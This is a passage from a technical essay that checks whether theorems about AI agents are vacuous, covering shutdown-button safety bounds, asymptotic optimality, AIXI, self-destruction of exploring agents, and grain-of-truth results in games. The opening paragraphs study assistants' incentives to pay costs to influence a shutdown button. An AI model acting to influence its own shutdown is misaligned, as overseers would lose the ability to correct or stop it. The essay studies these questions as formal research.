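The safety margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions. The example weights give margins of 96, 100 and 8, so the bound is about 0.145 times the combined error. With perfect planning, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% requires a model error below about 0.017, on a total score that ranges from −552 to 302. The abstract describes the error as a mean square, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories, which can be large even when the system is accurate on average.

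The bound for many rounds requires a much stronger assumption. With a discount factor γ, a reward one round later counts γ times as much, and every margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. This requires a very impatient assistant, as the following calculation (not part of the theorem) shows. The margin Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅ is less than α₄. The conditions on the weights make α₁ larger than 1.5α₄, and α₂ and α₃ each larger than α₄, so M is larger than 4.5α₄. The assumption therefore requires 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/10. With the example weights, it must be below about 0.0072.

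Thornley's Third Theorem connects patience with a willingness to accept losses to influence the button, and Nayebi's guarantee over many rounds covers only assistants with almost no patience (γ below 1/10). The guarantee's bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. For ten rounds, this factor is over a billion. If there are no errors, the bound is zero. Otherwise, the rest of the formula must be below one billionth for the bound to fall below 1, and a probability bound above 1 is uninformative.

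Nayebi adds a guarantee that people will be no worse off over many rounds than if they had shut the assistant down immediately. It holds when the combined error is below a limit proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task score over all histories without a safety failure and B is an upper bound on task scores. Nayebi calls the limit non-vacuous when g is at least B. But g cannot exceed B, so the limit is always zero or negative, and the guarantee covers no assistant with any error.

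## Checking which class of agents a theorem covers

Whether any agent meets a theorem's conditions can depend on the class of policies the theorem covers, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, two researchers proved in 2011 that no agent with a deterministic policy meets a natural definition of learning to act optimally. In 2019, three researchers, including one of the first two, described an agent that meets the definition and makes some of its choices at random.

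### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment has to explore, so it cannot act optimally from the first step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether it can do so in the long run. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward r<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1. A discount function gives each step's reward a weight γ<sub>t</sub>, and Γ<sub>t</sub> is the total weight of step t and all later steps. After a history h of t − 1 steps, the value of policy π in environment μ is

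V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>(h) = (1/Γ<sub>t</sub>) × E[γ<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>t+1</sub>r<sub>t+1</sub> + …]

Dividing by Γ<sub>t</sub> keeps the comparison meaningful. Without it, every policy's value would shrink to 0 over time, and all policies would look equally good in the limit. Let V<sub>μ</sub>\*(h) be the highest value that any policy can reach from the same history. (Bounded rewards and discounting guarantee that some policy reaches it.) The *shortfall* at step t is D<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>μ</sub>\*(h) − V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>(h), where h is the history that π has actually produced in μ. The two definitions are:

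- *Strong asymptotic optimality*: in every environment in the class, D<sub>t</sub> → 0 as t → ∞.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality*: in every environment in the class, (D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub> + … + D<sub>n</sub>)/n → 0 as n → ∞.

A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. If it has entered a trap where every action earns 0, its shortfall is 0, so it counts as optimal.

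Lattimore and Hutter write in their abstract that "no agent can satisfy the strong version". They later define a policy as a function from histories to actions, which is narrower than "agent" suggests because such a policy always does the same thing after the same history.

### Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 8

The environment class contains every deterministic computable environment, and the discount function is computable. The theorem has three parts:

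1. No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. If γ<sub>k</sub> = 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof of part 1 uses two actions, up and down. The numbers below assume geometric discounting with γ<sub>t</sub> = 0.9<sup>t</sup>. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives 0, so the best policy always plays up and has a value of ½. Suppose a policy π is strongly optimal, which requires its shortfall from the best value to approach 0. Each time π begins a run of three downs, its value is at most 0.9³ × ½ = 0.3645, a shortfall of at least 0.1355. It can therefore begin only finitely many such runs, so there is a step T after which π never plays down three times in a row.

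A second environment, ν<sub>T</sub>, matches μ except that after step T, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every down from then on. Always playing down gives rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which have a value of 0.81. But π never plays down three times in a row, so it never receives these rewards and its value stays at ½ or below. Its shortfall is therefore always at least 0.31. π cannot detect the difference from its history, since μ and ν<sub>T</sub> give it exactly the same rewards. For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter adjust the required number of downs in a row so that the shortfall in the second environment is always at least ¼.

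Part 2 resembles Putnam's argument about prediction. Given a program for π, we can write an environment that runs the program to compute π's next action and gives reward 1 for any other action. The best possible value is 1, and π always gets 0. This works only for computable π, because otherwise the environment would not be computable and would be outside the class.

In part 3, the agent becomes more farsighted as it ages. With these weights, Γ<sub>t</sub> = 1/t, so half the total weight from step t onwards lies beyond step 2t. At step 100, the agent cares as much about everything after step 200 as about the hundred steps before it. At step one million, the dividing point is step two million. Suppose up gives a reward of ½ and down gives ¼, and the agent reaches the prize only by playing down at every step from some step t to step 2t. If π makes such runs forever, its average shortfall is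 at least 1/64 infinitely often. If π eventually stops making them, there is an environment where the prize appears later. Always playing down is then worth 5/8, while π never finds the prize and gets at most ½.

With geometric discounting, however, weakly optimal policies exist. Lattimore and Hutter construct one that lists all the environments in the class and usually acts as if it were in the first one consistent with its history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions about log t steps long. With natural logarithms, it explores for roughly a hundred of the first million steps. Although they define policies as deterministic, they describe this one as essentially random and sketch how to replace its random choices with fixed sequences that pass every test for randomness. So under geometric discounting, deterministic policies can be weakly optimal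 but not strongly optimal.

### Why random choices help

In μ, a deterministic policy that ever plays three downs in a row does so with certainty and incurs the full loss. A policy that randomizes can make this run unlikely at any given time but still certain to happen eventually.

Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps. The expected number of explorations in the first million steps is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14.4. This sum grows without limit, reaching about 28 after a trillion steps, so the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1. But the probability that it explores at step one million is only one in a million.

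To find the prize in ν<sub>T</sub>, the agent must play down three times in a row. If it plays down with probability 1/t at step t, a run of three starting at step t has probability about 1/t³, and the expected number of runs over all time is only ¼. A probability of 1/∛t is enough, because the agent then completes about 13 runs in the first million steps and keeps completing them forever. At step one million it plays down 1% of the time, so its shortfall in μ is at most 0.005 and still falling. If the agent also switches permanently to down once down has paid 1, it is strongly optimal in μ and in ν<sub>T</sub> for every T. This agent is not in the literature but follows directly from the proof. No deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all these environments, because the proof of part 1 used only them.

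Allowing random policies also changes what the definition measures. The value of a random policy is an expectation over its own future tosses as well as the environment, and the shortfall has to approach 0 with probability 1. Three downs still cause as large a loss as before, but the definition measures the shortfall before the toss.

For this reason the agent must not commit to several actions in advance. If a single toss committed it to three downs, its value after the first would be at most 0.405, and this would happen infinitely often. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, finds this fault in Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The agent's expected shortfall approaches 0. But in one of Leike's examples, each exploration takes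 two steps, and after the first the agent is committed to the second. With γ = 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.045 infinitely often, so it is not strongly optimal.

### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, for "inquisitive", that is strongly optimal in all computable environments. These include environments that involve chance, so the class is larger than the one in Theorem 8.

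Inq starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. It usually takes the action with the highest expected value. It also considers expeditions, which are plans for the next m steps that maximize how much it expects to learn. At each step, its probability of following a given m-step expedition is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. It is never committed to an expedition, because it must choose to continue on m separate occasions to complete one. Cohen and colleagues explain that if the agent had to finish long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often.

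The proof relies on Inq having only a finite amount of information to gain. Its expected gains therefore shrink, and its probability of exploring approaches 0. Once even the most informative expeditions would yield little new information, Inq can predict the results of any short course of action, including the best one.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring with a probability that falls with time can fail, because an environment may reveal something only on rare occasions. If those occasions are steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t will, on average, explore on only one of them. A slower decay would help in this case, but the occasions could be rarer still in another environment. Inq's exploration instead depends on what is left to learn.

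The theorem requires a *bounded horizon*, meaning that for any ε > 0 there is a number of steps m such that, at every time t, rewards more than m steps away carry at most a share ε of the total weight. Geometric discounting meets this requirement: with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, m = 459 is enough at every t. For agents that become more farsighted without limit, Cohen and colleagues (2019) "tenuously suspect" that strong optimality is impossible, but they leave the question open.

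Inq is not computable, and randomness alone does not make a computable agent weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter did not know whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues report that a simple change to part 2 rules out strong optimality for such programs. One version of the change also rules out weak optimality. When there are two actions, the environment can calculate the agent's probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for an action that the agent takes with probability at most 0.6. The agent's expected reward is then at most 0.6 at every step, although a reward of 1 is available, so its expected shortfall averages at least 0.4.

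Computable versions of Inq are possible when the environment class is small. In simulated grids with a single source of reward, an approximation did about as well as an earlier agent, BayesExp, and it did better than Thompson sampling on the larger grid. These tests show that the exploration method is practical, but the approximation is not an example of the agents covered by the theorem about all computable environments.

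The known results depend on the class of policies, on the class of environments and on the discount function:

| Optimality | Environments | Policies | Discounting | Does any policy qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | deterministic, computable | deterministic | any computable | no (Lattimore and Hutter) |
| strong | all computable | random allowed | bounded horizon | yes, Inq (Cohen and colleagues) |
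| strong | all computable | random allowed | unbounded horizon | unproved |
| weak | deterministic, computable | deterministic | geometric | yes (Lattimore and Hutter) |
| weak | deterministic, computable | deterministic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | no (Lattimore and Hutter) |
| weak | all computable | random allowed | horizon grows more slowly than t | yes, BayesExp (Leike, citing Lattimore) |
| either | all computable | computable | any | no |

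*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) has a table that lists strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" without qualification, citing Theorem 8. The caption concludes that weak asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial notion that is possible. This is true of the paper's policies, which are deterministic by definition. A reader who missed that definition would take every theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents to be vacuous.

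### Do optimal agents destroy themselves?

One such theorem, an alarming safety result from Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper, concerns any *event*, meaning any property of the agent's whole infinite history. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which acting in some fixed, computable way for k steps would bring about the event with probability above some fixed ε > 0. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. The theorem also assumes *No Heaven*, which means that in the true environment no course of action has a value approaching 1. Maximal rewards may still occur infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

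**Theorem 1.** If the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues (2020) call the agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible, because an advanced agent that cannot even destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability.

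The proof generalizes the one about up and down. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. Then some computable environment matches the true one so far but would give maximal rewards forever after one more try. The agent never makes that try, so it is not strongly optimal in that environment. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often, including whatever might destroy it. If each try is fatal with a probability of at least 1/1000, the probability of surviving 10,000 tries is below 0.00005, and that of surviving infinitely many is 0.

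Theorem 1 is vacuous unless some agent and environment meet its hypotheses. The up/down environment μ satisfies No Heaven, since no value there exceeds ½. Inq is strongly optimal for discount functions with a bounded horizon, so the theorem covers at least one agent. But Theorem 1 does not require a bounded horizon, and nobody has proved that a strongly optimal agent exists for unbounded ones. Cohen and colleagues suspect that none does. If they are right, the theorem is vacuous for those discount functions.

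Theorem 2 in the same paper makes a similar claim about weakly optimal agents, but the dangerous situation must make up a positive share of the agent's time. This theorem is not vacuous for horizons that grow more slowly than t, because BayesExp is weakly optimal for them. With weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, by part 3 of Theorem 8, so Theorem 2 is vacuous for deterministic policies. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent all end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven assumption.

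Anyone who builds AI systems will care most about computable agents. No computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so both theorems, as stated, are vacuous for such agents. The theorems are also narrower than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, the results apply to any agent that chooses actions, observes payoffs and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. AIXI fits that description because it gives a positive probability to every computable environment, but the paper notes that AIXI may stop exploring because of the risk, and so may not be asymptotically optimal.

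The argument carries over to a computable agent in a smaller environment class. Suppose that, in the up/down example, each completed run of three downs has a 1/1000 probability of destroying the agent, unless the prize has become available. An agent that is strongly optimal in all these environments must keep making the runs, so in the environment with no prize it will be destroyed with probability 1. The agent that plays down with probability 1/∛t is an example, and a program with a source of random numbers can implement it. However, its risk of destruction in the first million steps is only a little over 1%, and the risk takes more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps to reach one half. Theorem 1 guarantees eventual destruction or incapacity but gives no bound on how long this takes. An agent that explores more often could be destroyed much sooner.

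The word "incapacitated" can also mislead. A chess program has no way to destroy itself, but that doesn't impair it. Cohen and colleagues make this point and also concede that a formally defined event might become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to lost ability. The theorem covers any event, so it applies equally to good ones. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent will also do any particular good thing that stays accessible.

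Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a goal other than asymptotic optimality. They propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who may be human. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control approaches 0. This guarantee is more modest than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor's judgment.

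### AIXI and a theorem with nothing to apply to

Hutter's AIXI uses a mixture like the one for predicting sequences, but over environments that respond to actions. The class contains all computable environments ν, including random ones, and the prior probabilities w(ν) are higher for environments with shorter programs. For any sequence of actions, the mixture environment ξ gives a sequence of observations and rewards the probability

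ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) ν(observations and rewards | actions)

AIXI is a policy that is optimal in ξ:

AIXI(h) = the action a with the highest Q<sub>ξ</sub>\*(h, a)

where Q<sub>ξ</sub>\*(h, a) is the highest value achievable in ξ after history h and action a. If several actions tie, any of them will do. The definition is satisfiable, although no computable policy meets it.

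Being optimal in the mixture is different from doing well in the actual environment. Hutter published an important theorem about the latter in 2002. A policy is *self-optimizing* if its shortfall approaches 0 in every environment in the class and along every infinite history, including histories the policy would not produce. As Lattimore and Hutter report, the theorem is that if a class has any self-optimizing policy, then AIXI, with its mixture taken over that class, is also self-optimizing.

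The theorem is correct, but Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policies. For computable discount functions, this follows from the results above. If such a policy existed, AIXI would be self-optimizing too. With ties broken in a fixed way, AIXI would then be a deterministic policy that is strongly optimal along its own history, which part 1 of Theorem 8 rules out. The theorem's "if" clause is therefore false for this class, so the theorem implies nothing about AIXI in this case.

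Inq's existence does not change this, because Inq learns enough from the informative histories its own exploration produces. It need not do well after somebody else's uninformative history. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's later statement of it is not explicit about how the histories arise. If a policy explores well, the theorem shows that AIXI would act almost optimally if it continued from that policy's history, but AIXI's own history may contain too little exploration.

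Hutter's theorem does have content for some smaller classes, such as ergodic finite Markov decision processes. In these environments, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent like AIXI is strongly optimal there if its horizon grows without limit, because it could explore the whole environment afresh at any time and the lost reward would become a negligible part of what it cares about. With a bounded horizon, the result fails for some priors. Inq's condition on the horizon is the reverse, so shortsighted agents are not always the easier case.

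An example in Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of ½ that it always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, more than the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it always gives 0 rises to 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe action. If the uncertain action starts giving 1 at a later step, the agent will never find out and will get only half the available reward from then on. Lattimore and Hutter cite Orseau's 2010 proof that AIXI is not even weakly optimal in all computable environments, which refuted Hutter's conjecture.

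AIXI does meet another definition. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is, in the class of all computable environments. For any policy π and any rival, there is a history after which they act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π does and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse there. The environment only needs to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not. An agent that repeats the same action forever is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

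The *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its value in the mixture ξ at the start. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but the score depends on the prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. For any computable policy π and small ε > 0, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*. It gives weight ½ to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows π, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. The ordinary mixture gets weight ε/2, which is a share of ε/(1 + ε) of the total (the weights may sum to less than 1). Deviating is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as the value of following π exceeds ε. If the agent is rewarded for predicting a bit correctly and π succeeds only one time in three, AIXI also does worse than a coin toss.

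With such priors, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on the original measure. With another prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of prior.

### Claims about AIXI since 2025

Recent papers sometimes overlook these limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter measure and identifies the main difficulty as the incomputability of both. The upper bound holds by definition for a fixed prior, but more computing power would not settle which prior to use.

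*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) calls an agent universal if, given enough time, it matches or surpasses every other policy in all computable environments. It then says that "AIXI achieves this in theory", which Orseau's result contradicts. The paper is more careful when it claims that a variant called Self-AIXI eventually matches a fully informed agent in self-optimizing environments, because such a result is possible for that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits AIXI with Pareto optimality and self-optimization, but also says that AIXI may never act optimally under a bad prior and that better exploration can help.

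Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, change both the agent and the definition. Their agent, AIQI, learns to predict its own future rewards without modeling the environment, and it takes a random action with a small fixed probability. Because this probability never falls to 0, they relax the definition so that, with probability 1, the shortfall must eventually stay below ε or arbitrarily close to it. They prove that AIQI can meet this definition for any ε > 0. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's prior must give positive probability to the correct prediction of its rewards, which depend on its own policy. They satisfy this condition with a tool from the study of agents that model other agents. They also use their method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI, without what they call the "ad-hoc assumptions" of an earlier proof.

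Kim and Lee cite Theorem 8 for the claim that no deterministic policy meets the relaxed definition when ε is below ¼. The proof of part 1 doesn't quite establish this. It finds a shortfall of ¼ in the second environment only by assuming that the shortfall in μ disappears, and the runs of downs guarantee a shortfall of only ⅛ in μ. A small change to the environments fixes the proof, at least for geometric discounting. Let up give a reward of ½, and let each down begin a long stall during which every action gives 0. In a second group of environments, down instead gives 1 from some late step onwards. If the stalls are long enough, a deterministic policy that plays down infinitely often in the first environment has a shortfall close to ½ each time it does so. A policy that eventually stops playing down has a shortfall of ½ forever in one of the others. So Kim and Lee's claim is true, and no deterministic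 policy meets the relaxed definition for any ε below ½.

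## Proving that a useful agent of the defined kind exists

The most direct way to prove that an agent exists is to describe one and check that it meets each condition of the definition, as Cohen and colleagues did with Inq. Readers can then study the agent itself, for instance how fast it learns. But the described agent may be one that no program can run, as is the case with Inq.

Some definitions are circular, so there is no obvious agent to describe. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player in a game, such that no player can gain by changing policy alone. Each policy must be a best reply to the others, so we cannot work out any of them first. Fixed-point theorems avoid this problem by proving that a function f has a fixed point, which is an x such that f(x) = x. In the simplest case, f is a continuous function that takes numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0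 and 1. Since f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, it must equal 0 somewhere. John Nash used a more general theorem of this type to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium. Such theorems do not identify the fixed point, and there may be several.

We can also build a sequence of objects that come ever closer to meeting the definition, and prove that their limit meets it. We need to prove this about the limit itself because it can lack a property that every object in the sequence has. For example, the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … are all below 1, but their limit is not. Even when the limit meets the definition, we may not know how close we are to it. A function is *limit-computable* if some program produces a sequence of answers that converges to the correct one, even if we can't tell when the answers are close. The halting problem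 is limit-computable because we can answer "no" while the program in question is running and change to "yes" if it stops. The answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but seeing a "no" doesn't tell us whether it is final.

### Players who must predict one another

Research on Bayesian players has used all of these methods. Suppose two players repeat the same game forever. Each has a prior over the other's possible policies, updates it after every round, and chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted payoff. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that such players learn to predict how the game will continue and come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, if their beliefs are compatible with the policies they actually use. In an earlier version for two players, they expressed the condition as a *grain of truth*, meaning that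 each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual policy.

Learning to predict follows for the same reason as for the mixture ξ, except that the prior probability of the true policy replaces the weight w(k).

The theorem is not vacuous, because a Nash equilibrium gives a trivial example that satisfies its assumptions. If each player is certain from the start that the other will play a particular equilibrium policy, and both are right, the priors contain the truth and each player's policy is a best reply, but neither player learns anything. A useful example needs a wide class of policies, a prior that gives each of them positive probability, and a best reply to that prior that is also in the class. Finding one is the *grain of truth problem*.

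Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains the policies g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>, g<sub>3</sub>, … and g<sub>∞</sub>. Policy g<sub>n</sub> cooperates until round n and defects from then on, g<sub>∞</sub> never defects first, and all of them defect forever once the opponent has defected. A player who believes that the opponent's policy is in this class expects defection forever after any defection, and should then also defect forever. Before any defection, the player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever, and each choice matches a policy in the class, so the class always contains a best reply.

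In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out that adding a single policy, tit for tat, breaks this property. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. The following example, with numbers that are not from their paper, shows what goes wrong. Each player gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9. A player assigns a probability of about 30% to the opponent playing tit for tat, about 70% to the opponent always defecting, and a negligible probability to any other policy in the class.

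The player's best plan is to defect in round 1 and see what the opponent does. If the opponent also defected, the player defects forever. If the opponent cooperated, it is almost certainly playing tit for tat, so the player cooperates from round 2 on to restore mutual cooperation. This plan is worth 0.3 × 29.3 + 0.7 × 10 = 15.79. The best policy in the class, which cooperates until the opponent defects, is worth only 15.3. No policy in the class defects first and then switches to cooperating, so the best reply lies outside the class. We could add this plan to the class, but then players would have to consider replies to it.

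### Why larger classes fail

The class of all policies contains all the replies it needs, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many policies. The class of all computable policies is countable, but it lacks some of the replies it needs, for the reason that Putnam found in prediction.

In the game of *matching pennies*, a player whose prior gives positive probability to every computable policy has no computable best reply to that prior. Each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 has such a prior and plays a computable best reply to it. Player 2 can then run player 1's program before each round and show the side that player 1 is less likely to show. Player 2's policy is computable, so player 1 learns to predict it and could win almost every round. But player 2's policy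 holds player 1 to at most about half the rounds, so player 1's policy was not a best reply. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

John Nachbar generalized this difficulty in papers of 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize his result as a conflict between four conditions on a class of policies:

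- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of actions.
- *Purity*: there is an ε > 0 such that, for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class takes only actions to which the random one gives a probability above ε.
- *Consistency*: each player always has a reply in the class that is within ε of the best.

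In matching pennies, the conflict arises roughly as follows. Consistency means that player 1 has a nearly best reply π in the class. Purity means that the class also contains a deterministic policy such that π takes each of its actions with a probability above ε. Symmetry means that the class contains the policy that always does the opposite of this deterministic one. If player 2 uses that opposite policy, player 1 loses each round with a probability above ε. But learnability means that player 1 learns to predict player 2 and could win almost every time, so π is more than ε below the best reply.

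Nachbar's result doesn't apply to games in which one action is never worse than another and sometimes better, such as the prisoner's dilemma. That is why Kalai and Lehrer's small class could exist.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, shifts each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomizes only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and after the shift the probability of an exact tie is zero, so both players act deterministically. If both also predicted correctly, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one of them fails to predict or to act on the prediction. In *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), they conclude that in some very simple games of this kind, players almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately, and almost never come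 close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Reflective oracles

The argument about computable policies relies on player 2 being able to calculate what player 1 will do and then do the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, removed this possibility with an imaginary device that sometimes answers at random. An *oracle* is something that a program can query as it runs, even if no program could calculate the answers. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability above p. T may itself query the oracle. In Leike and colleagues' version, where programs output 0 or 1, the answers must obey two rules:

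- If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is 0.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. These cases occur when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and can also occur when T sometimes runs forever and outputs nothing.

A program can query the oracle about itself with p = ½ and then output the opposite of the answer. No oracle that gives a fixed answer of 0 or 1 can always be truthful, because this program makes either answer false. If a reflective oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires q = 1. If q is above ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, and the second rule requires q = 0. Only q = ½ is consistent, because the program then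 outputs each number half the time and neither rule applies.

If a program outputs the *same* number as the oracle's answer, q can be 0, ½ or 1, so there are many different reflective oracles.

To see how such an oracle lets an agent act optimally, suppose that the agent must choose between actions a and b, whose highest achievable values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. An agent that can only calculate these values to a chosen precision might never find out which is larger, because they might be exactly equal. With the oracle, it can use a program that outputs 1 with probability

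½ × (1 + V(a) − V(b))

and query whether this exceeds ½. If V(a) = 0.7 and V(b) = 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the answer must be 1 and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the answer may be random, but then both actions are optimal.

Leike and colleagues use this to build a class of environments that can contain agents optimal for the same class. The class consists of every program that can use random numbers and one fixed reflective oracle. Programs that run forever made the mixture ξ incomputable, but here the oracle assigns any missing probability to 0 or 1, so every program yields a complete probability measure. A program with access to the oracle can then calculate a mixture over the whole class, so the mixture is itself in the class. The optimal policy for the mixture also needs only the oracle. An environment that contains other agents of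 this type is therefore in the class too, and each agent's prior gives it positive probability.

### Does a reflective oracle exist?

The original proof uses a fixed-point argument, which Leike and colleagues describe as non-constructive and dependent on the axiom of choice. They replace it with a search that approaches a reflective oracle in the limit. The search lists all possible queries as q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub>, q<sub>3</sub>, …. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability that the oracle answers 1, chosen from the multiples of 1/2<sup>k</sup>. At stage 3, for example, each of the three queries has nine possible values, which gives 729 candidate assignments. To test a candidate, the search runs the programs in those queries for k steps each and checks whether their output so far breaks either rule. It then looks for a candidate at the next stage that agrees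 with the current one up to a small rounding error, and backtracks if there is none.

Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the search can revisit it only finitely often. The search's choices eventually settle, and their limit is a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, but a version of the argument about self-contradicting programs shows that it is not computable.

Leike and colleagues describe this as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist, but it still relies on the original proof. To show that the search never runs out of candidates, they start from a reflective oracle, whose existence the original theorem guarantees, and round its answers to get a suitable candidate at every stage. The search adds a program that approximates an oracle already known to exist, but it doesn't provide a bound on the error after any given amount of computation.

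### What the class achieves in games

The class includes all computable policies, and its members can reason about one another, so it is a far better witness than a single equilibrium or a list of dates for defecting. It avoids Nachbar's conflict by violating purity. Wyeth and colleagues give an example of a policy with actions 0 and 1. At step t, it queries whether the t-th program is more likely to choose 1, then chooses 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list of programs, so this policy is certain to act differently from each one at the step that matches its place on the list.

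Foster and Young's obstacle doesn't apply for two reasons. The class requires computable payoffs, and a real number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never computable. The oracle also determines the missing probabilities, so it can adjust the players' expectations until the two sides of the coin are exactly equal in value. The results are compatible because they cover different games, but if real payoffs contain continuous noise, Foster and Young's result is more realistic.

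Even if players' priors contain a grain of truth, meaning they give the truth a positive probability, play may never approach an equilibrium when the players don't know which game they are playing. In Leike and colleagues' example, two Bayesian players repeat matching pennies, and each sees only its own rewards. One repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but would win all of them by always showing heads. Each player has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own policy, so neither experiments, and play never approaches an equilibrium even though both priors contain a grain of truth. Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough that, in any computable game, known or not, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1.

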